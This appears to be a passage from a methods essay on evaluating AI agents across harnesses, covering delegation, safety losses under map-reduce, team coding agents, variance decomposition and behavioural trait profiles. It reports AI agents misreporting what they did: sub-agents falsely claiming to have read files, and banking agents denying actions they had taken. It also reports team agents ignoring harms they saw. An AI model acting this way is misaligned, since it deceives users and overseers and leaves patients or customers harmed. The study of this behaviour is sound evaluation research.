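To get that estimate, an evaluator can fix the gap in advance. Each run would start from a saved point at which 80 of 100 files have been read, and the conditions would differ only in whether the agent or its sub-agents had read them. If the evaluator then asked for the report immediately and allowed no more reading, every run would have the same gap of 20 unread files to disclose.

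### When the harness splits the question

In OverclaimBench, the agents decided how to divide the work. A harness can also impose a division, and the way it does so may matter more than the fact that several calls to the model take part. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, common misconceptions, the refusal of harmful and harmless requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with an opinion the user has expressed). The October revision of the paper analyses 60,112 scored answers from four configurations:

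- In the direct configuration, the model answers the question in a single call.
- In the ReAct configuration, the model reasons and can use three simple tools, such as a calculator, over up to five rounds.
- In the multi-agent configuration, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it once.
- In the map-reduce configuration, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls called workers answer them, and a final call combines the results.

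The models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time in the direct configuration. ReAct and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.4 to 8.1.

Part of the loss had little to do with the models' values. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the model often dropped the answer options when it split the question. Gringras inspected 150 map-reduce runs. Answer options appeared in 75 of the questions before the split, but reached the first worker in none of the runs, the second in 3 of 148 and the third in 5 of 125. The final call received the full question again, but had to choose an answer based on work from calls that usually hadn't received the options.

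To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and ran five models on 200 questions about bias and misconceptions. Across the five models, 854 of 1,000 answers were safe in the direct configuration, 681 under ordinary map-reduce and 784 with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss, but the note may have contributed, since it gave the workers a new instruction in addition to the missing information.

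A smaller comparison supports the same conclusion. On 50 bias questions, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 28 points under Gringras's map-reduce but only 4 under a version built with LangChain, a widely used agent framework. In the LangChain version, the workers also saw the original question. An evaluator's conclusion about how delegation affects bias would have depended heavily on which version they tested.

The instructions given to the extra calls also matter. In a further experiment, Gringras gave each model three chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. With minimal instructions, accuracy on the bias benchmark stayed within 4 points of the direct answer for all six models. With instructions to review aggressively for bias, accuracy fell for every model, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. In many of the errors, the model answered that the matter could not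 be determined even though the passage contained the answer. A study that adds reviewers but reports only the number of agents therefore leaves out an important part of the treatment, the reviewers' instructions.

The average of −7.3 points also hides large differences between models. The last column below comes from the separate test on 200 questions:

| Model | All benchmarks, map-reduce minus direct | Sycophancy benchmark only | Loss recovered by restoring the options |
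|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | −16.8 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | −4.2 | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | +3.3 | 40% |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | +1.2 | 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 | +18.8 | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | no data | not tested |

On the sycophancy questions, Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion 49.0% of the time when asked directly and 32.2% under map-reduce, while Llama 4 went from 11.0% to 29.8%. Opus therefore resisted over four times as often as Llama when asked directly, but the two were nearly equal under map-reduce. The average change over five models was +0.4 points, where positive means safer answers, so the average hides the large changes in both models. Llama's rise may not mean that it became more independent, because when a model starts from 11%, almost anything that makes its answers more random will raise the score.

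Gringras looked for a cause in the sub-questions. Opus resisted 18.7% of the time when it included the user's political leaning, values or opinions in them, and 46.0% of the time when it did not. These details may not explain the difference, because Opus wrote the sub-questions itself. The comparison therefore groups runs by something the treatment produced, and the questions in which Opus mentioned the user's politics may have been harder to resist anyway. Gringras also warns of this. Deleting the details from a random half of the sub-questions would test whether they reduce resistance.

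Unreadable answers raise the same problem. Opus's answers to the multiple-choice questions were unreadable 0.3% of the time in the direct configuration and 5.7% under map-reduce. Opus's score on those questions falls by 14.7 points under map-reduce if the evaluator counts unreadable answers as unsafe, and by 10.7 points if the evaluator drops them. Dropping them removes far more answers from the map-reduce condition than from the direct one, while counting them as unsafe keeps the groups comparable but treats a formatting failure as a safety failure. It is therefore best to report both figures, as Gringras does.

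The results call for some caution because Opus 4.6 was both the main model used to build the test software and one of the models tested. Without Opus, the overall map-reduce effect shrinks to −5.6 points but remains clear.

### How teams change what agents check

The workers in map-reduce answer short questions, but in longer projects delegation can also change whether anyone checks the finished work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of nine agents that all ran on the same Claude model. The team's manager divided the job into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. The coders shared a workspace but could not message one another.

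One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a safety goal, catching at least 95% of cases, and a business goal, keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose between them. The other task was a news recommender that had to limit misinformation while attracting views, and again the two goals conflicted. The researchers ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times. The table shows how many points lower the team's safety score was than the single agent's:

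| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Neither the single agent's score nor the gap on another task would have predicted how its team behaved.

To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen it fail patients, and tried to fix it. The teams generally did less of this, even though any of their nine agents could have done it. Coders often kept to their own part, and some who saw a harmful result ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research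 on why bystanders in a crowd fail to help.

They then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours accounted for. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on average across the five models. Among runs that were alike in testing, discovery and fixing, the gap was only 3.9 points, so the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the original gap. On the recommender, the same comparison reduced the gap only from 12.4 to 10.4 points, or by 16%. Agents rarely discovered harm there, doing so in about 7% of team runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task.

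The 84% is weaker evidence than the gap itself, because the researchers assigned agents to work alone or in teams but only observed who tested and who fixed. In runs where an agent tests the program, the agents may also be more careful in other ways. The reported fixing rates apply only to runs in which an agent discovered harm, so they have the same weakness as rates among incomplete reviews.

The experiments with different team designs give more direct evidence. Neither peer review, even with a safety focus, nor a group chat reliably closed the gap. The best design made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and had the manager write a safety document before dividing the work. These teams scored 31.8 points higher than ordinary teams on the sepsis task, which put them above the single agents, and 8.5 points higher on the recommender,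 which left them slightly below the single agents. The study covers only Claude models. It also doesn't show how agents behave in teams they set up themselves, because the researchers imposed the teams.

In OverclaimBench, delegation made the work more thorough, but the file review was easy to divide and the main agent was told to combine the findings itself. In the sepsis task, the danger appeared only when someone ran all the parts together, and nobody in the ordinary team had that job.

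These results affect how to score any agent that can create a team. Suppose models A and B both test the finished program in 90% of the runs they do alone and 50% of the runs they do as a team. When each model can choose, A forms a team in 80% of its runs and B in 20%, so A tests the program in 58% of its runs overall and B in 82%. This 24-point gap comes entirely from how often each model delegates, although it makes B look much more careful.

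A buyer can use the 58% and 82% without adjustment. An evaluator who wants to compare carefulness as a separate trait needs to test both agents with delegation forbidden and again with it required, and should report both rates. Sorting the free-choice runs into solo and team runs afterwards can't replace these tests, because A may form teams for different jobs than B does.

The score should cover the whole team's work, including any test that a sub-agent ran, and the record should show which agent ran it. This matters most for honesty. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges in its Opus 5 system card that the model can pass on sub-agents' claims to the user without verifying them. If a sub-agent falsely reports that it read 30 files and the main agent repeats this, the user is misled even though the main agent may have believed the claim. An evaluator can count the false report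 once for the team, then check the main agent's context to see whether it invented the claim or failed to verify it.

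## Run several models on several platforms

Switching a capability on and off for one model shows how it affects that model, but another model may react very differently, as the Claude models did to working in teams. An evaluator needs a crossed design to tell whether a difference comes from the model, the platform or a particular pairing of the two. In this design, every model runs on every platform with the same tasks, budgets and scoring.

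The smallest crossed design has two models and two platforms. Suppose it produces these delegation rates, which are again hypothetical:

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model B | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Average | 60% | 25% | 42.5% |

Model A delegates twice as often as model B on platform 1, but B delegates more often than A on platform 2. An evaluator who ran only A on platform 1 and B on platform 2 would report that A leads by 50 points. If the models were swapped, B would lead by 20 points.

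### Split the variation into parts

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five models in five harnesses on medical tasks, three times each, and wrote every result as a sum:

y(m, h, s) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h) + ε(m, h, s)

The left side is the average result of model m in harness h on repetition s of the task set. On the right, μ is the overall average, α(m) is the model's average minus μ, and β(h) is the harness's average minus μ. The interaction γ(m, h) is the average for the pairing of m and h minus those three terms. The last term, ε, is the result of one repetition minus the average for its pairing.

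In the example, μ is 42.5, α is 7.5 for A and −7.5 for B, and β is 17.5 for platform 1 and −17.5 for platform 2. Adding these terms gives a predicted delegation rate of 67.5% for A on platform 1. The actual rate is 80%, so the interaction is 12.5 points. It is also 12.5 for B on platform 2, and −12.5 for the other two pairings.

Squaring each term and averaging over the four pairings gives the size of each part:

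| Part | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 7.5² = 56.25 | 11% |
| Platform | 17.5² = 306.25 | 59% |
| Interaction | 12.5² = 156.25 | 30% |
| Total | 518.75 | 100% |

The parts add up exactly to the total because every model ran on every platform equally often. The example leaves out the repeated-run part, which requires more than one run of each model-platform pairing.

Without any interaction, A would lead B by the same 15 points on both platforms. In a two-by-two grid, the order reverses when the interaction effect is larger than the model effect, as it is here (12.5 against 7.5). A small interaction can therefore reverse the order of two models with similar average scores, while a large one may leave the order unchanged if the averages are far apart. For this reason, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* recommends counting the reversals as well as measuring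 the interaction.

Even within that paper, "harness variance" has two meanings. The main one is how much each model's results vary between harnesses, and the other is the platform part alone. A's rates of 80% and 20% each lie 30 points from their average, which gives a variance of 900. B's variance is 25, so the average for the two models is 462.5. This is the sum of the platform part (306.25) and the interaction (156.25).

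Wang and colleagues prove that the averaged version equals the platform part plus the interaction in a balanced design. The averaged "model variance" also includes the interaction (56.25 + 156.25 = 212.5). An evaluator could therefore use the same four rates to report that the platform matters 2.2 times as much as the model (462.5 / 212.5) or 5.4 times as much (306.25 / 56.25). The two versions always agree on which is larger, but the ratio is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states how it was defined.

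### What can distort the shares

The shares also depend on what the total variance includes. The split above compares average rates. If the evaluator instead analyses individual runs, each of which either contains delegation or doesn't, the total also includes differences between runs of the same pairing. With the same rates, the model then accounts for 2.3% of the variance, the platform for 12.5% and the interaction for 6.4%. The remaining 79% comes from those differences between runs.

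A factor that explains little of the overall variance can still have a large effect on one model. According to *The Harness Is the Model*, the type of harness explained only 0.5% of the variance in the safety answers that Gringras collected. Yet in the same study, splitting the question among several workers lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by more than 15 points.

Structural zeros shift the shares in the opposite direction. If the evaluator adds a third platform that has no sub-agents, both models score zero there, the platform's share rises from 59% to 81%, and the model's falls from 11% to 3%. The new runs contain no information about how readily either model delegates, so the grid should exclude platforms that make the behaviour impossible.

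Chance is harder to remove, because if each pairing has only one set of runs, random differences between the sets end up in the interaction. With 10 independent runs for each pairing in the example, chance alone would add about 48 on average to an interaction of 156; with 100 runs, it would add about 5. Repeating the task set shows how large these random differences are. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice on 445 programming tasks in each of three harnesses. In the first round, the harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, which on its own would have looked like a significant harness effect. Over both rounds, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

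An interaction can also arise from the percentage scale. Suppose a platform multiplies every model's odds of delegating by four. A model that starts at 50% rises to 80%, but one that starts at 80% rises only to 94%. The gains are 30 and 14 points, even though the platform multiplied both models' odds by the same amount. Repeating the split on log-odds removes this kind of interaction, but a reversal of order remains under any such change of scale.

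### Does the harness outweigh the model?

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that on long tasks, among leading models of similar ability, the harness often affects performance more than the model does. A model receives only the context that the harness builds, so even a stronger model, which makes fewer errors, can't correct one that the harness doesn't report. This is a good reason to expect the harness to affect performance, but it doesn't show how much real harnesses differ.

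The paper reports an experiment that ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on each of three harnesses, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The simplest harness kept the whole history in the context and didn't retry failed tool calls. The fullest one summarised old steps, retried failures, had the model check its work and could go back to an earlier checkpoint. Changing the harness moved GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by at most 5. The average variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance across models. Of the total variance in the nine published scores, about 3% comes from the model, 88% from the harness and 9% from the interaction between them.

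The team chose models that were within 0.8 points of one another on a coding leaderboard and built the harnesses to differ, so the models were almost certain to have only a small effect. The paper doesn't claim that the ratio is universal. It also counts six reversals in the models' order across nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on gaps of half a point, or one attempt in 200, between models that had tied in the first of the two rounds.

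Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, got nearly the opposite result from a grid of the same shape. They ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks, counting one attempt at each. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7%, the harness 0.3%, and their interaction 0.4%. None of these explained the remaining 65%. The model, harness and interaction shares are small beside the 88% above because they are shares of the variance in individual attempts, but the model accounts for 80% of the three combined.

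Liu and Han compared the effect of changing the harness or the model with the effect of repeating a run unchanged. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the outcome on a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also gave 13%, and changing the model gave 26%. For the two Qwen models, in 12 cases two harnesses had opposite outcomes on a task in both rounds. The same harness succeeded both times in only 5 of them, about what chance would produce.

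Some pairings were exceptions. OpenCode finished 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set of tasks, but 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest. Part of its deficit with Qwen probably came from replies that hit a length limit. Claude Code prompts the model to continue such a reply, but OpenCode doesn't, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way failed. Raising the limit increased successes from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts, but the difference was not quite significant.

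#### Why the answers differ

The table makes three of the grids comparable by leaving out tasks and repeated runs. The shares are recalculated from the published figures.

| Study | Grid | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | 3 models, 3 harnesses, coding | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 models, 5 harnesses, medicine | 71% | 15% | 15% |
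| Dan and colleagues | 3 models, 3 harnesses, coding | 80% | 9% | 11% |

Much of the disagreement comes from which models are in the grid. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, Inkling scored between 84% and 92%, and the other two models scored between 96% and 98%. Without Inkling, the models differ little. Switching between GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 changed the score by 0.6 to 1.9 points, while changing the harness moved GLM-5.3 by 0.9 points and Kimi K3 by 1.7. This comparison comes closest to testing the argument about well-matched models, and the results support neither side, although most of these gaps could be chance with scores this near the ceiling. Wang and colleagues saw a similar shift on questions about long patient histories. The averaged harness variance was 0.64 times the averaged model variance with all five models, and 1.45 times with three of them.

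How much of the variance each factor explains also depends on the task. In the medical study, the harness alone explained 25% on the patient histories, which were too long for the model to read at once. On large data workflows, where success was rare, differences between repeated runs accounted for 40%. Averaged over all four kinds of task, the published shares were 58% for the model, 12% each for the harness and the interaction, and 18% for repeated runs.

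The harness can matter more when an agent has a small context window or few steps. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared a harness that kept the full conversation with a version that shortened old tool results and reacted when the work stalled. The second version solved more tasks when the context window was small, but the two performed similarly on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro when it was large. In the experiment with the 88% share, agents were limited to 50 steps, and runs in the simplest harness often used them all. This may be another reason the harness mattered so much there.

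The share of variance attributed to models or harnesses depends on which ones the evaluator chooses. An evaluator who picks similar models and dissimilar harnesses will get a large harness share almost automatically. For a claim about a trait, it is more useful to know how many points each model's score changed between platforms and whether the models' ranking stayed the same.

### When one harness has different tools

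Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found some of the largest harness effects, but one detail of the set-up makes them hard to interpret. GAIA is a benchmark of general research questions that call for browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three harnesses, with three attempts at each of 139 questions:

- ReAct is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.
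- Planner-Actor-Rater divides the work among three roles, and the last reviews progress and can ask for revisions.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a plan without tools, then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. An interaction test confirmed that the harness's effect differed between models (p < 0.0001). On the easier questions, the gap between ReAct and Planner-Actor-Rater shrank as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model in the experiment. But on the harder questions, Opus answered 56% correctly in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater, a 28-point gap that was slightly larger than those for Haiku and Sonnet.

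All three harnesses were meant to have the same tools, but ReAct kept the browser from its original version, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. Any difference between ReAct and the others, including the 28-point gap, could therefore come from the structure of the loop, the choice of tools, or both. Starace acknowledges this problem and identifies the comparison between the other two harnesses as the one unaffected.

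That contrast is much smaller for Opus. In the statistical model, the two planning harnesses raised its log-odds of success over ReAct by similar amounts, 1.20 and 1.29. Other models did show a difference between the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86% of the harder questions correctly with planner-then-executor and 75% with Planner-Actor-Rater, while Haiku did clearly worse with planner-then-executor on the easier questions. Without ReAct, there is still evidence that model and harness interact, but not of a 28-point effect of loop structure.

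The behavioural results have the same flaw. On the harder questions, agents made 22.0 tool calls per attempt in ReAct, 8.8 in Planner-Actor-Rater and 6.4 in planner-then-executor. The ReAct figure may be higher because those agents had a browser, and opening a page and moving around it can take several calls where a search tool needs one. Only the difference between 8.8 and 6.4 is safe to attribute to structure.

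A technical fault also affected only the Claude models, because their provider returned an error code that the test software couldn't read. The 28-point gap for Opus excludes the affected attempts, and it falls to 14 points if they are counted as wrong answers. A crossed design protects against confounding only while the pairings differ only in model and harness, so it needs the same inventory and checks before the first run as a simple comparison.

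### Action patterns

Scores can hide much of what a harness does to behaviour. On two of Wang and colleagues' four kinds of task, the harnesses differed mainly in whether the agent delivered an answer. For a given model, the share of attempts with an answer varied by as much as 54 points between harnesses. On the questions that the model answered in every harness, its scores usually varied by only 2 to 6 points. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in the ZeroClaw harness, 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations ran out of time. Counting those missing answers as a sign that the model gives up easily would mistake an effect of the harness for a trait of the model.

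Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, measured working style directly. They labelled each turn of a run by its main action, such as searching, editing or testing, and worked out what share of the turns each action took up. They then compared these shares using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of shares P and Q, with M as their average, it is

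JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

where H is the entropy in bits. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two agents have no actions in common. An agent that spends 80% of its turns searching and 20% editing differs by 0.28 bits from one with the opposite habits. Moving from an even split to 56% and 44% gives less than 0.003.

The same model behaved differently in two different harnesses by 0.17 to 0.35 bits, about as much as the pair with opposite habits. Two versions of the model in the same harness differed by 0.0003 to 0.0029 bits. Every difference between harnesses was at least 59 times as large as any difference between versions.

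The experiment shows that the harness changed the agents' habits a lot and that a further round of training barely changed them. It does not show that harnesses shape working style 59 times as much as models do, because the two versions were nearly the same model. Both were Qwen3-8B after the same initial training, and one was then trained further on recorded runs of 183 tasks, which raised its average success rate by an estimated 0.77 points. To compare the harness with the model, Le and colleagues would have had to run a model from another family in the same harnesses. Some of the difference between harnesses probably also comes from what their tools allow, which no model could change.

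Liu and Han did use distinct models, but they measured behaviour differently. They compared the sets of files edited in two attempts at the same task, with identical sets scoring 1. The score was 0.80 when the same setup was rerun, 0.79 when the harness changed and 0.74 when the model changed. The choice of files therefore depended slightly on the model and not detectably on the harness, even though the harnesses offered different tools.

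These two results are compatible because a harness can change how an agent looks for a fault without changing where the agent finds it. An evaluator should therefore expect some traits to carry over between platforms better than others, and calculate the split separately for each trait.

### Failure patterns

How an agent fails often looks like part of its character. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* describes three patterns of failure, each found in a different harness with both models tested, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5. In Goose, agents that got stuck stopped and said they were stuck. In OpenHands-SDK, they kept going until they either accepted a plausible but wrong solution or ran out of turns. In OpenCode, they committed only to solutions that passed the tests, but ran out of time more often.

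Both models showed all three patterns, so the apparent honesty in Goose and the apparent overconfidence in OpenHands-SDK aren't specific to one model. With only two models and 50 tasks, the study can't rule out that a third model would behave differently.

In other grids, some patterns follow the model. According to *Pairing Matters* (2026), coding models have distinct failure profiles that remain visible in different harnesses, although the severity of each tendency depends on the pairing of model and harness. For example, getting stuck in loops or exhausting its budget accounted for 95% of Qwen3-Coder's failures in SWE-agent, 64% in AutoCodeRover, 51% in OpenCode and 32% in OpenHands. It is fair to say that Qwen3-Coder tends to get stuck in most of these harnesses, but the share measured in any one of them would be a poor guide to the others.

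These are percentages of failed runs, and the harness affects which runs fail. The share of failures due to loops can fall because the agent loops less or because it fails more often for other reasons. The number of loop failures per 100 runs would distinguish these two cases.

The range of models also matters. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) compares a light harness with two that impose more elaborate procedures. Under the elaborate ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-122B failed 26 times, and 25 of those answers broke the required format, typically because the model added explanations. Two much smaller models often worked on the wrong file instead, even in the light harness. Testing only the two larger models would have suggested that the harness determines how agents fail.

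### Acting too early and breaking rules

Changing the harness can reverse a model's apparent character without changing its score. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents gather the necessary evidence before taking a consequential action, such as issuing a refund. They ran each of five models in two harnesses, one associated with the model's developer and a shared one built with the evaluation software Inspect.

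On tasks that called for one action, GLM-5.2 succeeded 32.1% of the time in its own harness, ZCode, and 31.3% in the shared one. The model looks hasty in ZCode, where it acted too early in 66% of cases and failed to act in 1%. In the shared harness it acted too early in 29% and failed to act in 37%, so it looks hesitant about as often as hasty.

The design was only partly crossed, because no other developer's model ran in ZCode. ZCode could encourage haste in any model, or the haste could be specific to GLM-5.2 in ZCode. Running one of the other four models in ZCode would help to distinguish these explanations.

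The banking study, *The Harness Is the Model*, ran every model in every harness. Four models acted as assistants in a simulated bank that allowed forbidden actions, so that each violation would appear in the log. The table gives the percentage of 156 cases in which the agent broke no rules and did everything it should have done.

| Model | Fixed pipeline | Tool loop | Policy by search | Long customer history | Reviewer |
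|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 93.6 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 91.7 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 93.6 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 88.5 | 84.6 | 89.7 | 85.9 | 92.9 |

Averaged over the models, the harnesses differ by less than 5 points, but qwen3.8-flash-next varies by 11.5 points across harnesses and deepseek-v4.1-flash by only 1.9. When the models have to search for the bank's policy, deepseek-v4-flash rises from last place in the tool loop to joint first, and qwen3.8-flash-next falls from second place to last.

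The model accounts for 25% of the variation in these rates, the harness for 33% and the interaction between them for 42%. The interaction figure should be read with caution because each pairing attempted each case only once, so it includes chance variation. The study's test for an interaction gave p = 0.07, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The safest ranking claim the table supports is that gemma-4-31b complies most often, since it comes first or joint first in four of the five harnesses.

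Some failures came from limited ability. Customers had 14 days to withdraw from a loan, and the models often miscounted the days. Agents handled 67% of these withdrawal cases correctly in the tool loop and the same percentage when a reviewer checked their work, probably because the reviewer was the same model and made the same mistake. An evaluator who wants to measure willingness to break rules should analyse such cases separately.

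The platform's log mattered as much as its tools. An exploratory part of the study found that in 26% of violations, the agent told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just carried out. Anyone who scored the conversations without the log would have recorded these violations as correct refusals.

None of these grids measured delegation, but an evaluator could do so at moderate cost. Four models have already run in both Claude Code and the modified Kimi Code, but on different tasks. Running all four in both harnesses on the same 100 tasks, twice, would take 1,600 runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked last in one harness and second in the other, and these runs would show whether its rank still changes when the tasks are the same.

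## Correct for platforms in runs already collected

Running every model on every platform is expensive, but researchers have already published hundreds of thousands of trajectories from many combinations of models and platforms. If evaluators could remove the platforms' effects from those runs by calculation, they would need fewer new ones. Zhao and colleagues tried this in the study of behavioural traits discussed earlier, using a method they call A-B-D (Agent Behavioral-Data).

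They gathered 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks and kept 27,803, covering 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 kinds of task. They removed fine-tuned versions of models, records that contained only a result, and runs too short to analyse. They also dropped any combination of model, task and harness with fewer than ten runs, and sampled at most 30 runs from each remaining combination.

They then described each run with 318 features. The language model GPT-OSS-120B read every step and labelled up to three short quotes from it with one of ten kinds of behaviour, such as planning or reasoning. These labels gave 211 features, such as planning's share of all labels. The other 107 came from the word-counting program LIWC-22 and include the percentage of polite words.

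### The equation

For each feature, Zhao and colleagues write the value in run i as a sum:

y(i) = μ + α(t) + β(h) + γ(m) + e(i)

The baseline is μ. The next three terms are the effects of the run's task t, its harness h and its model m, and e(i) is whatever those terms leave unexplained. The researchers estimate a separate effect for each task and each harness. They treat the model effects as draws from a bell curve centred on zero, which pulls the estimate for a model with few runs towards zero. Statisticians call an equation with both kinds of effect a mixed-effects model.

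The model term, γ(m), is included to keep differences between models from distorting the harness estimates. Suppose nine in ten runs on one harness come from a model that plans a lot. Without γ(m), the harness estimate would include that model's planning, and the correction would remove it. With γ(m), the estimate depends more on how the same models behave on other harnesses.

The researchers then subtract the estimated task and harness effects from each run. If planning makes up 30% of a run's labels, and the estimates are +4 points for the task and +8 for the harness, they subtract 12 points. Finally, they add the average subtraction across all runs back to each run, which keeps the overall average unchanged.

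### Three tests for a trait

A corrected feature had to pass three tests before the researchers treated it as a trait of the model. One of these, split-half reliability, removes features that depend on a few odd runs. For every model on every kind of task, the researchers randomly split the runs into two halves, averaged the feature in each half, and correlated the two sets of averages. They adjusted the correlation r with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), and required a result of at least 0.7, so an unadjusted correlation of 0.54 is enough to pass.

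For cross-task consistency, they correlated the models' averages on one kind of task with their averages on another, and required a mean of at least 0.3. The last test uses the intraclass correlation, the share of a feature's remaining variance that lies between models:

ICC = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(within))

Here σ²(within) is the variance among runs of the same model. The researchers required an ICC of at least 0.10. The share of labels assigned to planning passed, with a reliability of 0.96, a consistency of 0.52 and an ICC of 0.24. About three-quarters of the variation in planning was therefore between runs of the same model. A single run is weak evidence of how much a model plans, but an average over many runs can be precise.

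### Six factors

Of the 79 features that passed, 31 came from the behaviour labels and 48 from the word counts. Zhao and colleagues reduced them to six factors, each a group of features that rise and fall together across models.

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
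| Deliberate | Analyses each result before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences, not terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5.1 Codex |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.7 Plus |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with positive exclamations | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, MiniMax-M2.1 | GPT-5.6-Sol, Kimi K3 |
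| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words such as "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.6-Sol, MiniMax-M2.1 |

Some of the factor names are broader than what the features measure. A model with a high "responsible" score writes as if it were working alongside the reader, but the score doesn't show whether it works carefully. Planfulness is the only factor that rose with task success (correlation 0.38).

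### Self-reported personality

Personality questionnaires avoid the platform problem because they need no tools, but models' answers correlated only weakly with their behaviour when Zhao and colleagues compared their behavioural factors with self-reports of the Big Five personality traits. Energetic behaviour correlated with self-reported extraversion at 0.07, and planfulness with conscientiousness at 0.12. "Responsible" language correlated with agreeableness at 0.20, but in the wrong direction. The average size of the correlation over all 30 pairs was 0.11, and none was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers give about 0.30 as a typical figure for people.

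Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found a similar gap between models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour in purpose-built scenarios. But the new figures are weaker evidence of a gap than they look. The reported p-values imply about 65 models, which gives the 0.07 correlation a 95% interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.31. That doesn't quite rule out a link as strong as the one in humans. The factors may also match the questionnaire traits poorly, since saying "let me check" is a small part of what psychologists mean by extraversion. Even so, none of this evidence supports using a questionnaire in place of observed behaviour.

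### Does the correction isolate the model?

The equation has no interaction term, so any behaviour specific to one pairing of model and harness stays in the corrected data. The three tests don't reliably detect this behaviour. If people ran a model mostly on one harness, both random halves of its runs contain the same pairing effect, so the halves agree and the effect looks like reliability.

The pairing effect can also look like consistency across tasks. More than half of the final runs (14,296 of 27,803) come from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, which Zhao and colleagues divide into six of their 12 kinds of task. A model that ran on one harness throughout that benchmark has the same pairing effect in all six.

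The researchers removed each kind of task in turn and repeated the whole analysis to check that the results don't depend on any one kind. The planful and deliberate factors barely changed, but the absolutist factor changed considerably when they removed software engineering. They did not hold out harnesses in the same way. To test the claim that a profile belongs to the model, they could divide the harnesses into two groups, score every model separately in each, and correlate the two sets of scores.

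Their table of scores lists Claude Opus 4.5 twice, once under its plain name and once with a release date attached. The two entries are very probably the same model, yet they differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations on five factors and by 3.0 on the absolutist factor, where one scores 2.38 and the other −0.66. One pair is weak evidence, but it suggests that small differences between models in that table may come from where the runs were collected.

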